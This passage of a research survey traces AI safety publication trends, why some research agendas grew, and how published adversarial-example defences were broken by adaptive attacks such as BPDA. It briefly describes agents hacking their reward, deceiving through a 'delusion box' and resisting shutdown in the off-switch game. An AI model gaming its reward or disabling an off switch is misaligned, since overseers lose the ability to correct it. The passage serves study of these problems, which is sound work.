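| Subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
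| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its failures) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work people can't easily check) | 164 | 113 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of agents' goals and decisions) | 27 | 37 |
| Control (preventing harm even from a system that tries to cause it) | 9 | 2 |

The three-conference project found more than twice as many papers on adversarial robustness as Silva, who found more on red-teaming. Together, the two subjects account for 584 papers in one count and 549 in the other, or 25% of the safety papers in each. Much of the gap may therefore come from labeling similar papers differently, since a paper that attacks a language model to expose its weaknesses could reasonably go under either heading.

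Neither total measures the whole subfield of adversarial robustness. Silva counts a robustness paper as safety if it is about large language models or agents, but as reliability if it is about a narrow vision model. The typical paper on small changes to photographs therefore falls outside the safety total. Silva excluded such papers deliberately, following the definition of safety in AI companies' frameworks, which centres on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. The reliability class also includes research on uncertainty, so it probably contains most OOD detection papers.

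Silva shows how much this choice matters by comparing the results with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They used the broad definition of safety in the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes robustness and uncertainty. Of the 1,882 papers in Silva's collection that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's method classified only 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning. The last group includes papers that use safety vocabulary in another sense, such as work on cautious reinforcement learning.

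### The disagreement about 2020

At the three conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data, 19 of the 34 safety papers in 2020 (55.9%) were already on interpretability or closely related work. Robustness, red-teaming, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations together had only about six papers that year.

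Silva's rules explain at least part of this. Interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even if it studies a toy model. Adversarial robustness research counts only if it involves a language model or an agent. In 2020 a good deal of research in both subjects used small image classifiers, so a paper explaining how such a classifier works could count as safety, but a paper on defending one against attacks could not. The three-conference project also had a separate class for reliability, but its model apparently put more of the early robustness work in the safety class.

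The counts are also small. The three-conference project found 26 safety papers in 2020, so changing a few labels could reorder its list, and Silva marks shares based on fewer than 50 papers as unstable. Neither result is good evidence of which subject machine learning researchers as a whole worked on most in 2020. Leaving out image classifiers also excludes much of what Carlini and CSET counted, which is a problem when asking which subject attracted the most papers.

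Silva also tested how far the labels depend on the language model. A second model agreed with the first in 98% of cases on whether a paper belonged in safety or ethics at all. On whether that concern was a main aim of the paper, they agreed in 85% of cases. This sounds high, but most papers passed the test, so even two unrelated sets of labels would often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for such matches:

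κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Silva reports a κ of 0.46 for this label, which implies that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement. When a person reviewed 34 papers on which the two models disagreed, the first model was right on 29 of them. The exact number of safety papers is therefore uncertain, but this label did not create the rise, since the longer list of possible safety papers grew in the same way.

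### Alignment since 2022

The claim that alignment topics stayed small is accurate for these conferences until about 2022, but not since. From 2019 to 2022, the three conferences accepted 114 safety papers on all subjects combined, or 0.7% of their papers. At least 242 of the 457 papers on alignment training appeared in 2024 or later, because only 215 of the safety papers in the three-conference count date from before 2024. The actual figure must be higher, because many of those 215 were about robustness or interpretability.

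Alignment training also has more papers than adversarial robustness in both classifications, but this comparison leaves out most work on image classifiers. Carlini's list and its continuation gained more than 15,000 entries between late 2019 and September 2026. Most of these are probably not papers from the leading conferences, but the whole literature on adversarial examples is very likely larger than the one on alignment training.

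Even for the earlier years, the claim depends on what counts as alignment. Toner and Acharya had already found several thousand papers on reward learning, which is closely related to the problem of giving a system the right objective. If all of these count, alignment was perhaps half the size of robustness around 2021. Counting only papers written with that problem in mind would give a much smaller number, but the same test would then have to apply to robustness papers.

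Growth since 2022 has also been uneven. Agent foundations, the subject closest to MIRI's earlier theoretical work, fell from 17.6% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of papers barely changed, from about six to about eight, while the rest of the field grew. Control has nine papers in one count and two in the other. These figures probably understate both subjects, because safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, which neither count covers.

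### Who wrote the new safety papers

Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no visible link to organisations that specialise in AI safety. The three-conference project searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for names from its list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, which included the large AI companies. A language model then checked whether each match was a real connection or a passing mention.

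In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one, or 16%. The 2019 share is based on only nine papers, but the 2026 share is also well below the average of about 26% for all years. The project estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, too few to explain the difference. Open Philanthropy is the charitable funder acknowledged most often, in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

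The connected group produced thirty times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, but the output of others grew faster. People outside the safety organisations now write most safety research, as they do most research on adversarial examples. A researcher's affiliation doesn't show what they hope to achieve, since someone with no safety funding may be worried about advanced AI, and someone with a safety grant may be working on a problem that has little to do with it.

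## Why these two problems grew and other agenda items did not

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* allows a natural comparison between research topics because Amodei and colleagues presented five problems to the same readers in the same year and suggested a first experiment for each. The problems were distributional shift, side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and safe exploration. Two other subjects from early safety research, agent foundations and corrigibility (a system's acceptance of correction or shutdown), also belong in the comparison.

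Some of the problems had already been studied more than others. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the five. They suggested that side effects and reward hacking had received so little attention because side effects are more likely in complex environments, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward in a dangerous way. Few agents in 2016 met either condition, while anyone with an image classifier could produce an adversarial example.

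In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic counted publications on these topics up to the end of 2019. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant, but they did not read every paper. Adversarial robustness was among the high-volume topics and was growing strongly. Safe exploration, reward hacking and interruptibility (a close relative of corrigibility) were low-volume topics. Distributional shift was also low-volume, which seems at odds with the growth of OOD detection. The search may have missed papers that used other names, such as anomaly detection, or OOD detection may have grown later than adversarial robustness.

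### Side effects

A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way. Its designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else the robot should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues wanted a general penalty for changing the environment. They proposed testing it in a toy world with a simple goal and many vases, rearranged for each attempt so the agent could not memorise the layout.

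It is hard to say what counts as a change. If designers penalise every difference from the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing things. They can instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing can also be harmful. A self-driving car that minimises its effects from one moment to the next might stop steering.

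In 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* included a small test of side effects, in which the agent has to get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its surroundings (*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, 2021). The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by several large technology companies, produced a much richer test, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019). In this game, an agent earns points for creating or removing patterns of cells on a grid. Other patterns, coloured green, do not affect its reward. They are fragile, and the cells keep changing according to fixed rules, so careless play can cause damage that spreads.

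SafeLife's side-effect score compares two versions of a level, one in which the agent plays and one in which nobody touches the board. After the agent finishes, the program runs both for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square contains a green cell. It then calculates how far the cells would have to move to turn one result into the other. A cell that moves k squares adds

tanh(k / 5)

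to the score. This is about 0.20 for one square and 0.96 for ten, and a cell that has disappeared altogether adds 1. There are 100 fixed levels for each type of task, and a single processor core can simulate thousands of steps per second. Wainwright and Eckersley hoped that the benchmark would encourage research, as ImageNet had done for image classification. Their own agents learned the tasks but did a lot of damage, and a simple penalty helped only in some settings.

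Other researchers did take it up. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used SafeLife to test a method called attainable utility preservation, which replaces the ordinary reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

Each Qᵢ is the most the agent could still score on some unrelated goal i after acting, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the agent could score 10 points on one such goal while the vase is intact and 0 once it breaks. With λ = 0.5, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 points, which outweighs the 2 points saved by a shortcut that breaks it. Walking around the vase leaves Qᵢ unchanged, so there is no penalty. The method needed only one unrelated goal to work in SafeLife. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent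 that could carry over to new tasks.

Despite this, side effects remained a small topic. In a 2020 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored research areas for neglect on an "entirely subjective" scale, with 10 as the most neglected. He gave work on side effects 6 for 2015 and 5 for 2020, and expected 4 for 2030. Silva sorted safety papers into 19 categories, none of them for side effects, so any later papers on the subject are filed under other headings.

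### Safe exploration and reward hacking

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't predict, and some may do lasting damage. Before 2016, researchers had already studied ways to keep an agent within states from which it could recover, and ways to improve its performance in bad cases instead of its average performance. Engineers often used simpler methods, such as programming a robot helicopter to override its learned controller and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this would stop working once there were too many dangers to list, and asked for a set of toy environments with varied hazards. OpenAI released one such set, Safety Gym, in 2019. Its simulated robots have to reach a goal while the program counts how often they run into hazards.

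Safe exploration seems to have grown, though mostly as part of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward). Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that a significant portion of the papers they reviewed were about safe reinforcement learning, but they based this on how often words such as "agent", "control" and "explore" appeared, which is rough evidence. Toner and Acharya used "safe exploration" as a search term for robustness, but none of the three robustness clusters they kept was mainly about it.

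Reward hacking is harder to measure. To know whether an agent has cheated, a tester has to know what the designers wanted, and if the designers could have written that down as a formula, they would probably have used it as the reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* avoids this problem in toy worlds by hiding the true objective from the agent. Amodei and colleagues also suggested testing agents in a "delusion box", where an agent can distort its own perception so that it seems to be succeeding. They noted that most earlier work was theoretical.

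They also acknowledged that in the simple systems of 2016, developers could often correct a faulty reward without much harm. For example, a company whose advertising system promoted the wrong adverts could find the fault in testing or replace the system, losing some revenue in the meantime. This left little immediate demand for a general solution. Juric and colleagues gave a similar reason for the low count in 2019, saying that reward hacking and interruptibility were aimed more at long-term research goals. They added that some organisations may have chosen not to publish their work.

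### Scalable oversight and learning from human feedback

People can't check everything a system does during training. Amodei and colleagues proposed that an agent should learn from occasional careful judgements and use signals that are easier to obtain in between. The first experiment they proposed was to show an agent its reward in a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task and see whether it could still learn nearly as fast. The next was to have an agent learn Atari games from only a few direct rewards. They expected a good method to be useful for reinforcement learning in general, regardless of its relevance to safety.

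Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both co-written the 2016 agenda, published a method with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model then gives each clip a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are 2 and 0, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to match people's choices, and the agent then learns to earn a high score. The team used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good formula. In Atari games, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

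The method suits language models because judging whether an answer is good is often easier than writing one (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *What Is AI Safety?*). In 2022, OpenAI reported on InstructGPT, a set of language models trained partly this way. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

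Conference papers on alignment training became common after this. Silva links the growth of alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards to the release of chat models. In 2020, Critch had expected something similar. He scored the neglect of preference learning at 5 for 2015 and 1 for 2020, and predicted 0 for 2030.

The harder part of scalable oversight is supervising a system that can do a task better than its supervisor. One proposal is debate, in which a system defends its answer against another system while a person judges. Researchers can test such methods on a task that the model does better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, who then checks the result. Silva counted far fewer papers on this problem than on alignment training, though both come from the same part of the 2016 agenda.

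### Corrigibility and agent foundations

Early work on corrigibility was mainly mathematical. In the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can act at once or first give a person the chance to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person. Acting at once has an expected value of 0, while waiting has an expected value of +5 if the person stops the plan only when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable the switch, though it would gain nothing by waiting if it were certain its plan was good.

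*AI Safety Gridworlds* included a test of whether an agent interferes with being interrupted, but the problem had no standard dataset. No developer at the time needed to worry that its product would resist shutdown.

Agent foundations had even less to measure, since its results are definitions and theorems about decisions and agency. Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in the area came from MIRI, which had a small research staff and depended on donations. He also named the university groups of Vincent Conitzer at Duke and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, but saw little growth in academic work. His neglect scores were 9 for 2015, 8 for 2020 and 7 for 2030. Juric and colleagues note that MIRI had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its research, so paper counts understate its output.

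### Scores, costs and existing communities

Several explanations could account for these differences, and each should fit the topics that stayed small as well as those that grew. The table uses rough judgements to compare the topics as they stood around 2019. It includes interpretability, which was on several later agendas.

| Topic | Numerical test | Cheap to study | Established outside AI safety | Use in products | Large literature now |
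|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Some | Yes |
| OOD detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | No agreed one | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from human feedback | Partly | No | Yes | From 2022 | Yes |
| Safe exploration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes, mostly outside safety |
| Side effects | Yes | Yes | Little | Little | No |
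| Reward hacking | In toy worlds | Yes | Little | Little | Unclear |
| Corrigibility | In toy worlds | Yes | Little | None | No |
| Agent foundations | No | Yes | Yes | None | No |

A fixed numerical score makes it easy to show progress, but it was neither sufficient nor necessary for a topic to grow. Research on side effects did not grow as these two problems did, even though it had two benchmarks by 2019 and SafeLife gave researchers fixed levels and a carefully defined score. Juric and colleagues found that interpretability contributed more than any other subject to the growth of AI safety research, even though researchers could not agree on what an explanation is.

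The type of score may still matter, because a score that researchers can train models to improve probably leads to more publishable results than one they have to keep out of training. In robustness research, developers can train a model on the same kind of attack used to test it. Wainwright and Eckersley ruled this out for SafeLife because an agent penalised for damaging green cells during training would learn to protect green cells without learning to avoid side effects in general. Safe exploration also fits this explanation, since a designer can train a robot to avoid the hazards that the test counts. But nobody appears to have tested the idea.

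Low hardware requirements do not explain the pattern either. SafeLife runs on an ordinary computer and agent foundations needs hardly any equipment, while adversarial training takes far more computation than normal training. Image datasets had an advantage because so many people already used them. A researcher who had trained an image classifier could attack it with a few extra lines of code, whereas someone who wanted to study side effects had to learn a new environment and train an agent in it.

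This suggests that existing communities mattered, though the older ones in security and statistics probably mattered less than the new community around deep learning. Security researchers had been working on spam filters for about a decade before the robustness literature began to grow. Reward learning grew more steadily. The three most cited papers in Toner and Acharya's reward learning clusters date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, and the clusters are mainly about robots that work with people. Toner and Acharya suggest that interest in robotics was steadier, while deep learning boomed. Agent foundations could draw on game theory and decision theory, both much older than deep learning, but this did not make it grow.

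### Demand for reliable products

Of the explanations in the table, use in products fits the outcomes best. Juric and colleagues also attributed the growth of adversarial robustness and several other subjects mainly to near-term applications in areas such as transport, medicine and robotics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe research on robustness and anomaly detection as an effort to make the parts of AI systems more reliable, which any developer might want. Critch expected commercial incentives to keep robustness from being neglected.

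Regional differences are consistent with this. American researchers published the most on both robustness and interpretability. The European Union was a close second on interpretability. China's robustness research grew rapidly, but the country was much further behind on interpretability. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data protection law may be one reason, because it might give people a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. Differences in training or research interests could also have produced this pattern.

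Learning from human feedback is a better test because we can compare the same topic at different times. In 2017 it already had a working method, the backing of two leading AI companies and a place on a well-known safety agenda. The large growth in conference papers came after the method had improved a product. But language models also became much more capable over the same years, which gave researchers better systems to study, so we can't tell from this case how much products and more capable models each contributed.

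Demand is a weaker explanation for which version of robustness people studied. Given the doubts that Gilmer and colleagues raised about imperceptible changes, a company that wanted a reliable product would have had little reason to ask for defences against such changes. The prospect of safer cars and medical software may have made robustness easier to justify to reviewers and funders, while convenience led researchers to study small changes in images.

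### Government and philanthropic money

In 2019, the US military research agency DARPA announced two relevant programmes. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) funded defences against adversarial attacks, and the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) funded systems that could recognise unfamiliar situations and adapt to them. In 2021, Open Philanthropy made a series of grants for adversarial robustness research as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which it and Open Philanthropy both funded.

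These programmes came too late to have started the growth of adversarial robustness, which was already rapid by about 2017. Toner and Acharya found that publications rose quickly in both China and the United States from 2018 to 2020, and American grants are unlikely to explain the Chinese increase. The programmes could still have kept the work going or changed its direction. GARD and SAIL-ON began before publications on OOD detection surged in the 2020s, so their timing does not rule out a larger effect there. Ordinary research grants and company salaries must have paid for much of the earlier work on both problems, but that money was not set aside for AI safety.

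The philanthropic grants show that some robustness research had a safety purpose that its papers may not have mentioned. A paper might begin with self-driving cars even though its funder was worried about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also ran a fellowship for AI researchers, and Toner and Acharya used the fellowship's list of example topics, among other documents, to choose robustness, interpretability and reward learning as their three areas. People who cared about advanced AI therefore had some influence on the subfield after it became popular, though the number of papers they funded is unknown.

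Agent foundations is a useful test of whether grants make a subject grow. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI several large grants between 2016 and 2020, but the area did not become a large academic subject. The test is weaker because MIRI decided to keep most of its research private, which gave outsiders less to build on.

### Prestige

The prestige of adversarial examples may also have attracted researchers. Toner and Acharya report more than 6,000 citations for the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. A student who chose the topic could expect an audience and a supervisor who knew the literature. But much of that prestige came from the field's growth, so although it could have sped up that growth once the field was popular, it is less convincing as the original cause.

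*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was also prestigious. Its authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and it was the second most cited work in its cluster. If a well-known paper from respected institutions were enough to create a subfield, research on side effects should have grown more.

### How far the comparison goes

Three conditions together can explain most of these cases: the problem already occurred in systems that many researchers were using, they could study it with familiar tools, and the work had some value outside AI safety. Adversarial robustness and OOD detection met all three early. Learning from human feedback met them once companies had capable language models to sell. Side effects and corrigibility did not meet the first, because few people were using agents that could do much damage or resist shutdown.

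This is still weak evidence. Even if each of the four possible causes in the table is either present or absent, they can combine in sixteen ways. Nine topics can cover at most nine of these combinations, so many other explanations would fit equally well. The topics also overlap, since learning from human feedback developed out of research on oversight. People proposed most of these explanations after seeing which topics had grown, which makes it easy to find a pattern. A better test would be a prediction about a topic whose growth is still uncertain.

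Demand for research on side effects may now be growing, because companies sell language-model agents that can edit files, send messages and spend money. If demand is a major cause of growth, this research should expand over the next few years. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most work on side effects in these agents so far tests for them after training. One example is ToolEmu, which replaces real tools with a language model that imitates them, so mistakes do no harm.

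Several papers from 2026 build on the earlier research. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts attainable utility preservation by adjusting the size of the penalty as the system runs, instead of fixing it in advance, to limit how often violations occur. *HarvestBench* tests whether a language-model agent will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals when its instructions don't mention them. These papers show that researchers have found new uses for methods developed in toy worlds, but they are too few to establish that the topic is growing.

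*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on agents that could do favours for one another at the expense of an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, the share that harmed the absent team fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier changes seemed to work better, because agents could keep helping but choose safer ways to do it. Many software teams already run such checks, so companies may be able to reduce the most obvious side effects with ordinary engineering, as helicopter designers did with a rule to climb when near the ground. Demand for a general solution could therefore remain low.

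## Repeated tests of published adversarial defences

Researchers who publish a new defence usually report its robust accuracy under attacks they ran themselves, and a weak attack makes that figure too high. From 2017 onwards, a small group of researchers re-tested other teams' defences with attacks designed for each one, and found that most gave little or no protection. Adversarial training remained effective, and the best models still depend on it, but they are improving more slowly.

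### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

By 2017, most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so several teams tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose this. Some detectors used a second network to tell attacked images from natural ones, while others looked for unusual statistics or blurred the image. Carlini and Wagner first tested each detector against an attacker who did not know about it, then tested those that passed against an attacker who knew everything about them.

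One team, Grosse and colleagues, had given a classifier of handwritten digits an eleventh label, "adversarial", and trained it to use that label for attacked images. It caught 98.5% of the images from an attacker who ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the defended model. Their attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′)

The first part keeps the change small. The second, ℓ, is low when the model returns the label the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between them. The attack treats "adversarial" as one more label to avoid. It succeeded on every image, and the average change grew by only about 10%, from an ℓ2 length of 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, about which Grosse and colleagues had made no claims, the detector had to flag 40% of natural images to catch 70% of attacked ones.

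Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much weaker than their developers believed even against an attacker who ignored them. Carlini and Wagner also found that attacking with the most obvious loss function often made a defence look far stronger than it was. A team could therefore try in good faith to break its own detector, fail, and wrongly conclude that it worked.

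### How a defence can hide its gradient

A gradient attack uses the model's gradient to work out which way to move each input value. Some defences make the gradient unusable without removing the errors it would lead to. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

The cat classifier from the first section shows how this happens. It has 10,000 inputs with weights of size 0.01, the photograph scores +2, and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.05. Suppose the developers add a step that rounds every input to the nearest 0.1, and the rounded photograph still scores +2. Inputs of 0.43 and 0.431 both become 0.4, so a tiny change like this has no effect on the score, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack program that follows the gradient therefore leaves the photograph unchanged,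 and the classifier passes the test.

But the attacker can work out the directions as if the rounding did not exist and change every input by the full 0.05, as before. If the original values are spread evenly, about half of them cross to the next tenth and change by 0.1, while the rest round back to where they were. The score drops by

5,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 5

This is the same drop as without the rounding, and the classifier again labels the cat a dog.

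Athalye and colleagues named this trick Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the whole defence to get the model's answer, but replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If that step cleans up an image, the attacker can often treat it as changing nothing, because its output looks much like its input.

Randomness can also hide a gradient. If a defence resizes each image at random, the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients from several runs. Ten runs were enough for one defence. Other defences pass the image through a long loop of corrections. If each pass halves the gradient, 50 passes shrink it to about a millionth of a billionth, and the attacker has to find a way around the loop.

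Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed their defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences had obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on the attacker set in each paper. The table gives four examples.

| Defence | Robust accuracy reported | After the re-test |
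|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (such as rebuilding the image from patches of clean ones) | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more typical ones) | 46% | 9% |

The random resizing paper had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The thermometer encoding paper had also combined its method with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The re-test reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training gives alone. The combined model was trained against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

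Readers can often spot a hidden gradient from a paper's own results. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as a single-step attack, and an attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't. Allowing larger changes to the input should lead to more errors, and allowing unlimited changes should bring robust accuracy to zero. If the results break any of these rules, the attack has probably failed to find errors that exist.

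### Thirteen more defences

Researchers responded by testing more of their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to see whether the new tests were good enough. They broke all thirteen, and most were no more robust than a baseline model without the defence.

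One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the gradient is useless. The defence's designers intended this to stop gradient attacks. An attacker can instead try many small changes without using the gradient and keep the ones that help.

Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often tested a new defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it. The team's own attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known techniques. In a blog post about the work, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that the defences failed in basically the same way as those from 2018. He was most worried that the authors had argued at length that their defences did not hide gradients,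 when all of them did.

These studies do not show what share of all defences would fail. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas, so they are not a random sample. The ICLR set is better for estimating a rate because it covers nearly every defence of its type at one conference, but it is small and old. The three studies are also not fully independent, because Carlini co-wrote all of them. However, Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the researchers who proposed each defence, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

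### Sabre, a defence from 2024

In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper by Diallo and Patras on a defence called Sabre. Sabre filters noise out of an image before passing it to a classifier. Diallo and Patras reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at ε = 8/255.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found that some of the reported results could not be right. One was an accuracy of about 92.66% under attack with ε = 0.5. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Another was that accuracy on spoken commands rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under one.

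Diallo and Patras replied that natural recordings also contain noise, and that Sabre filters more heavily when there is more noise. They accepted the point about grey images in theory, but said that an attack would not necessarily find such changes. They had used "adaptive attack" to mean picking the most effective of several existing attacks, and considered attacks designed against Sabre outside the scope of their paper.

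Carlini then looked at the code and broke the defence by changing one line. Three more versions followed, and he broke each with one change.

| Version | Why the original attack failed | Carlini's change | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The test replaced a useful gradient with a poor estimate | Use the real gradient | 0% |
| Second | The gradient of a new rounding step pointed the wrong way | Approximate that gradient with BPDA | 0% |
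| Third | Another rounding step made the gradient zero | Ignore the rounding while searching | 0% |
| Fourth | Following the gradient made the model more accurate | Go in the opposite direction | 4% |

For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself because the authors could not supply theirs. He demonstrated the last attack in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The model labelled 92% of unaltered images correctly. On a subset of the images, the authors' own attack raised accuracy to 100%, and reversing the attack's direction lowered it to about 5%.

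It is unclear which version of Sabre produced the published results. According to Carlini, the authors first said rounding was a necessary part of the defence, then removed it and said the fourth version matched their original experiments. When he ran their attack on that version, accuracy rose to 100%, compared with the 93% reported in the paper. He sent them a set of adversarial examples to check, but they did not confirm whether these worked.

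One defence can't show how common such mistakes are, and Carlini chose this one to make a point. But reviewers at a leading conference missed warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had described six years earlier.

### Standard tests and the defences that held up

Adversarial training was one of the two ICLR 2018 defences without obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model to 47% on CIFAR-10, which was consistent with the original claims. Stronger attacks have since lowered the figure only slightly, to 44.04% on RobustBench, the public leaderboard. Mądry's team had also run all the checks for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommended.

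The leaderboard's maintainers started it because, after more than 2,000 papers, it was still unclear which approaches worked and which only appeared to. They test every model with AutoAttack, the fixed sequence of four attacks. Croce and colleagues note that in a large comparison, AutoAttack lowered almost all the published robust accuracies. The maintainers also restrict which models can enter, because some designs, such as those with zero gradients, are known to defeat standard attacks.

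AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, so the maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks. AutoAttack put the robustness of a k-winners-take-all model at 18.50%, but a more persistent search reduced this to 7.40%. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, scored 75.28%, the figure that Bunzel gives for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. An attack using BPDA has since lowered its score to 73.10%, which puts the model in second place. These errors of about two and eleven points are much smaller than those in papers that reported 60% for a defence whose real figure was zero.

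A certified defence goes further, with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated radius can alter the answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues set out the best-known method, randomized smoothing, in 2019. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the overall set of noisy copies, so it can't take many votes away from the winning label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, the answer can't change as long as the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is below

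R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The program estimates p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

This radius is small compared with the leaderboard's budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. To guarantee the answer against any such change with the same amount of noise, p would have to be about 0.99975. Adding more noise increases the radius for a given p but also makes the image harder to recognise.

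RobustBench lists one model with a different kind of proof that covers the full 8/255 budget. The model is provably correct on 32.24% of test images, so no future attack within the budget can push its accuracy below that. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the images that the model still classifies correctly under that attack. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, so few people would want to use it.

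### The best robust accuracy since 2018

RobustBench tests old and new models the same way, so its record is fairly consistent. The table shows selected models that were the best on the list when they appeared, with the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Date | Model or paper | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 44.04% |
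| 2019 | *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* | 65.87% |
| 2023 | *Robust Principles*, trained with 50 million synthetic images | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues' model, trained with 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% |

The 2024 model was still first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper from June, also ranks it first.

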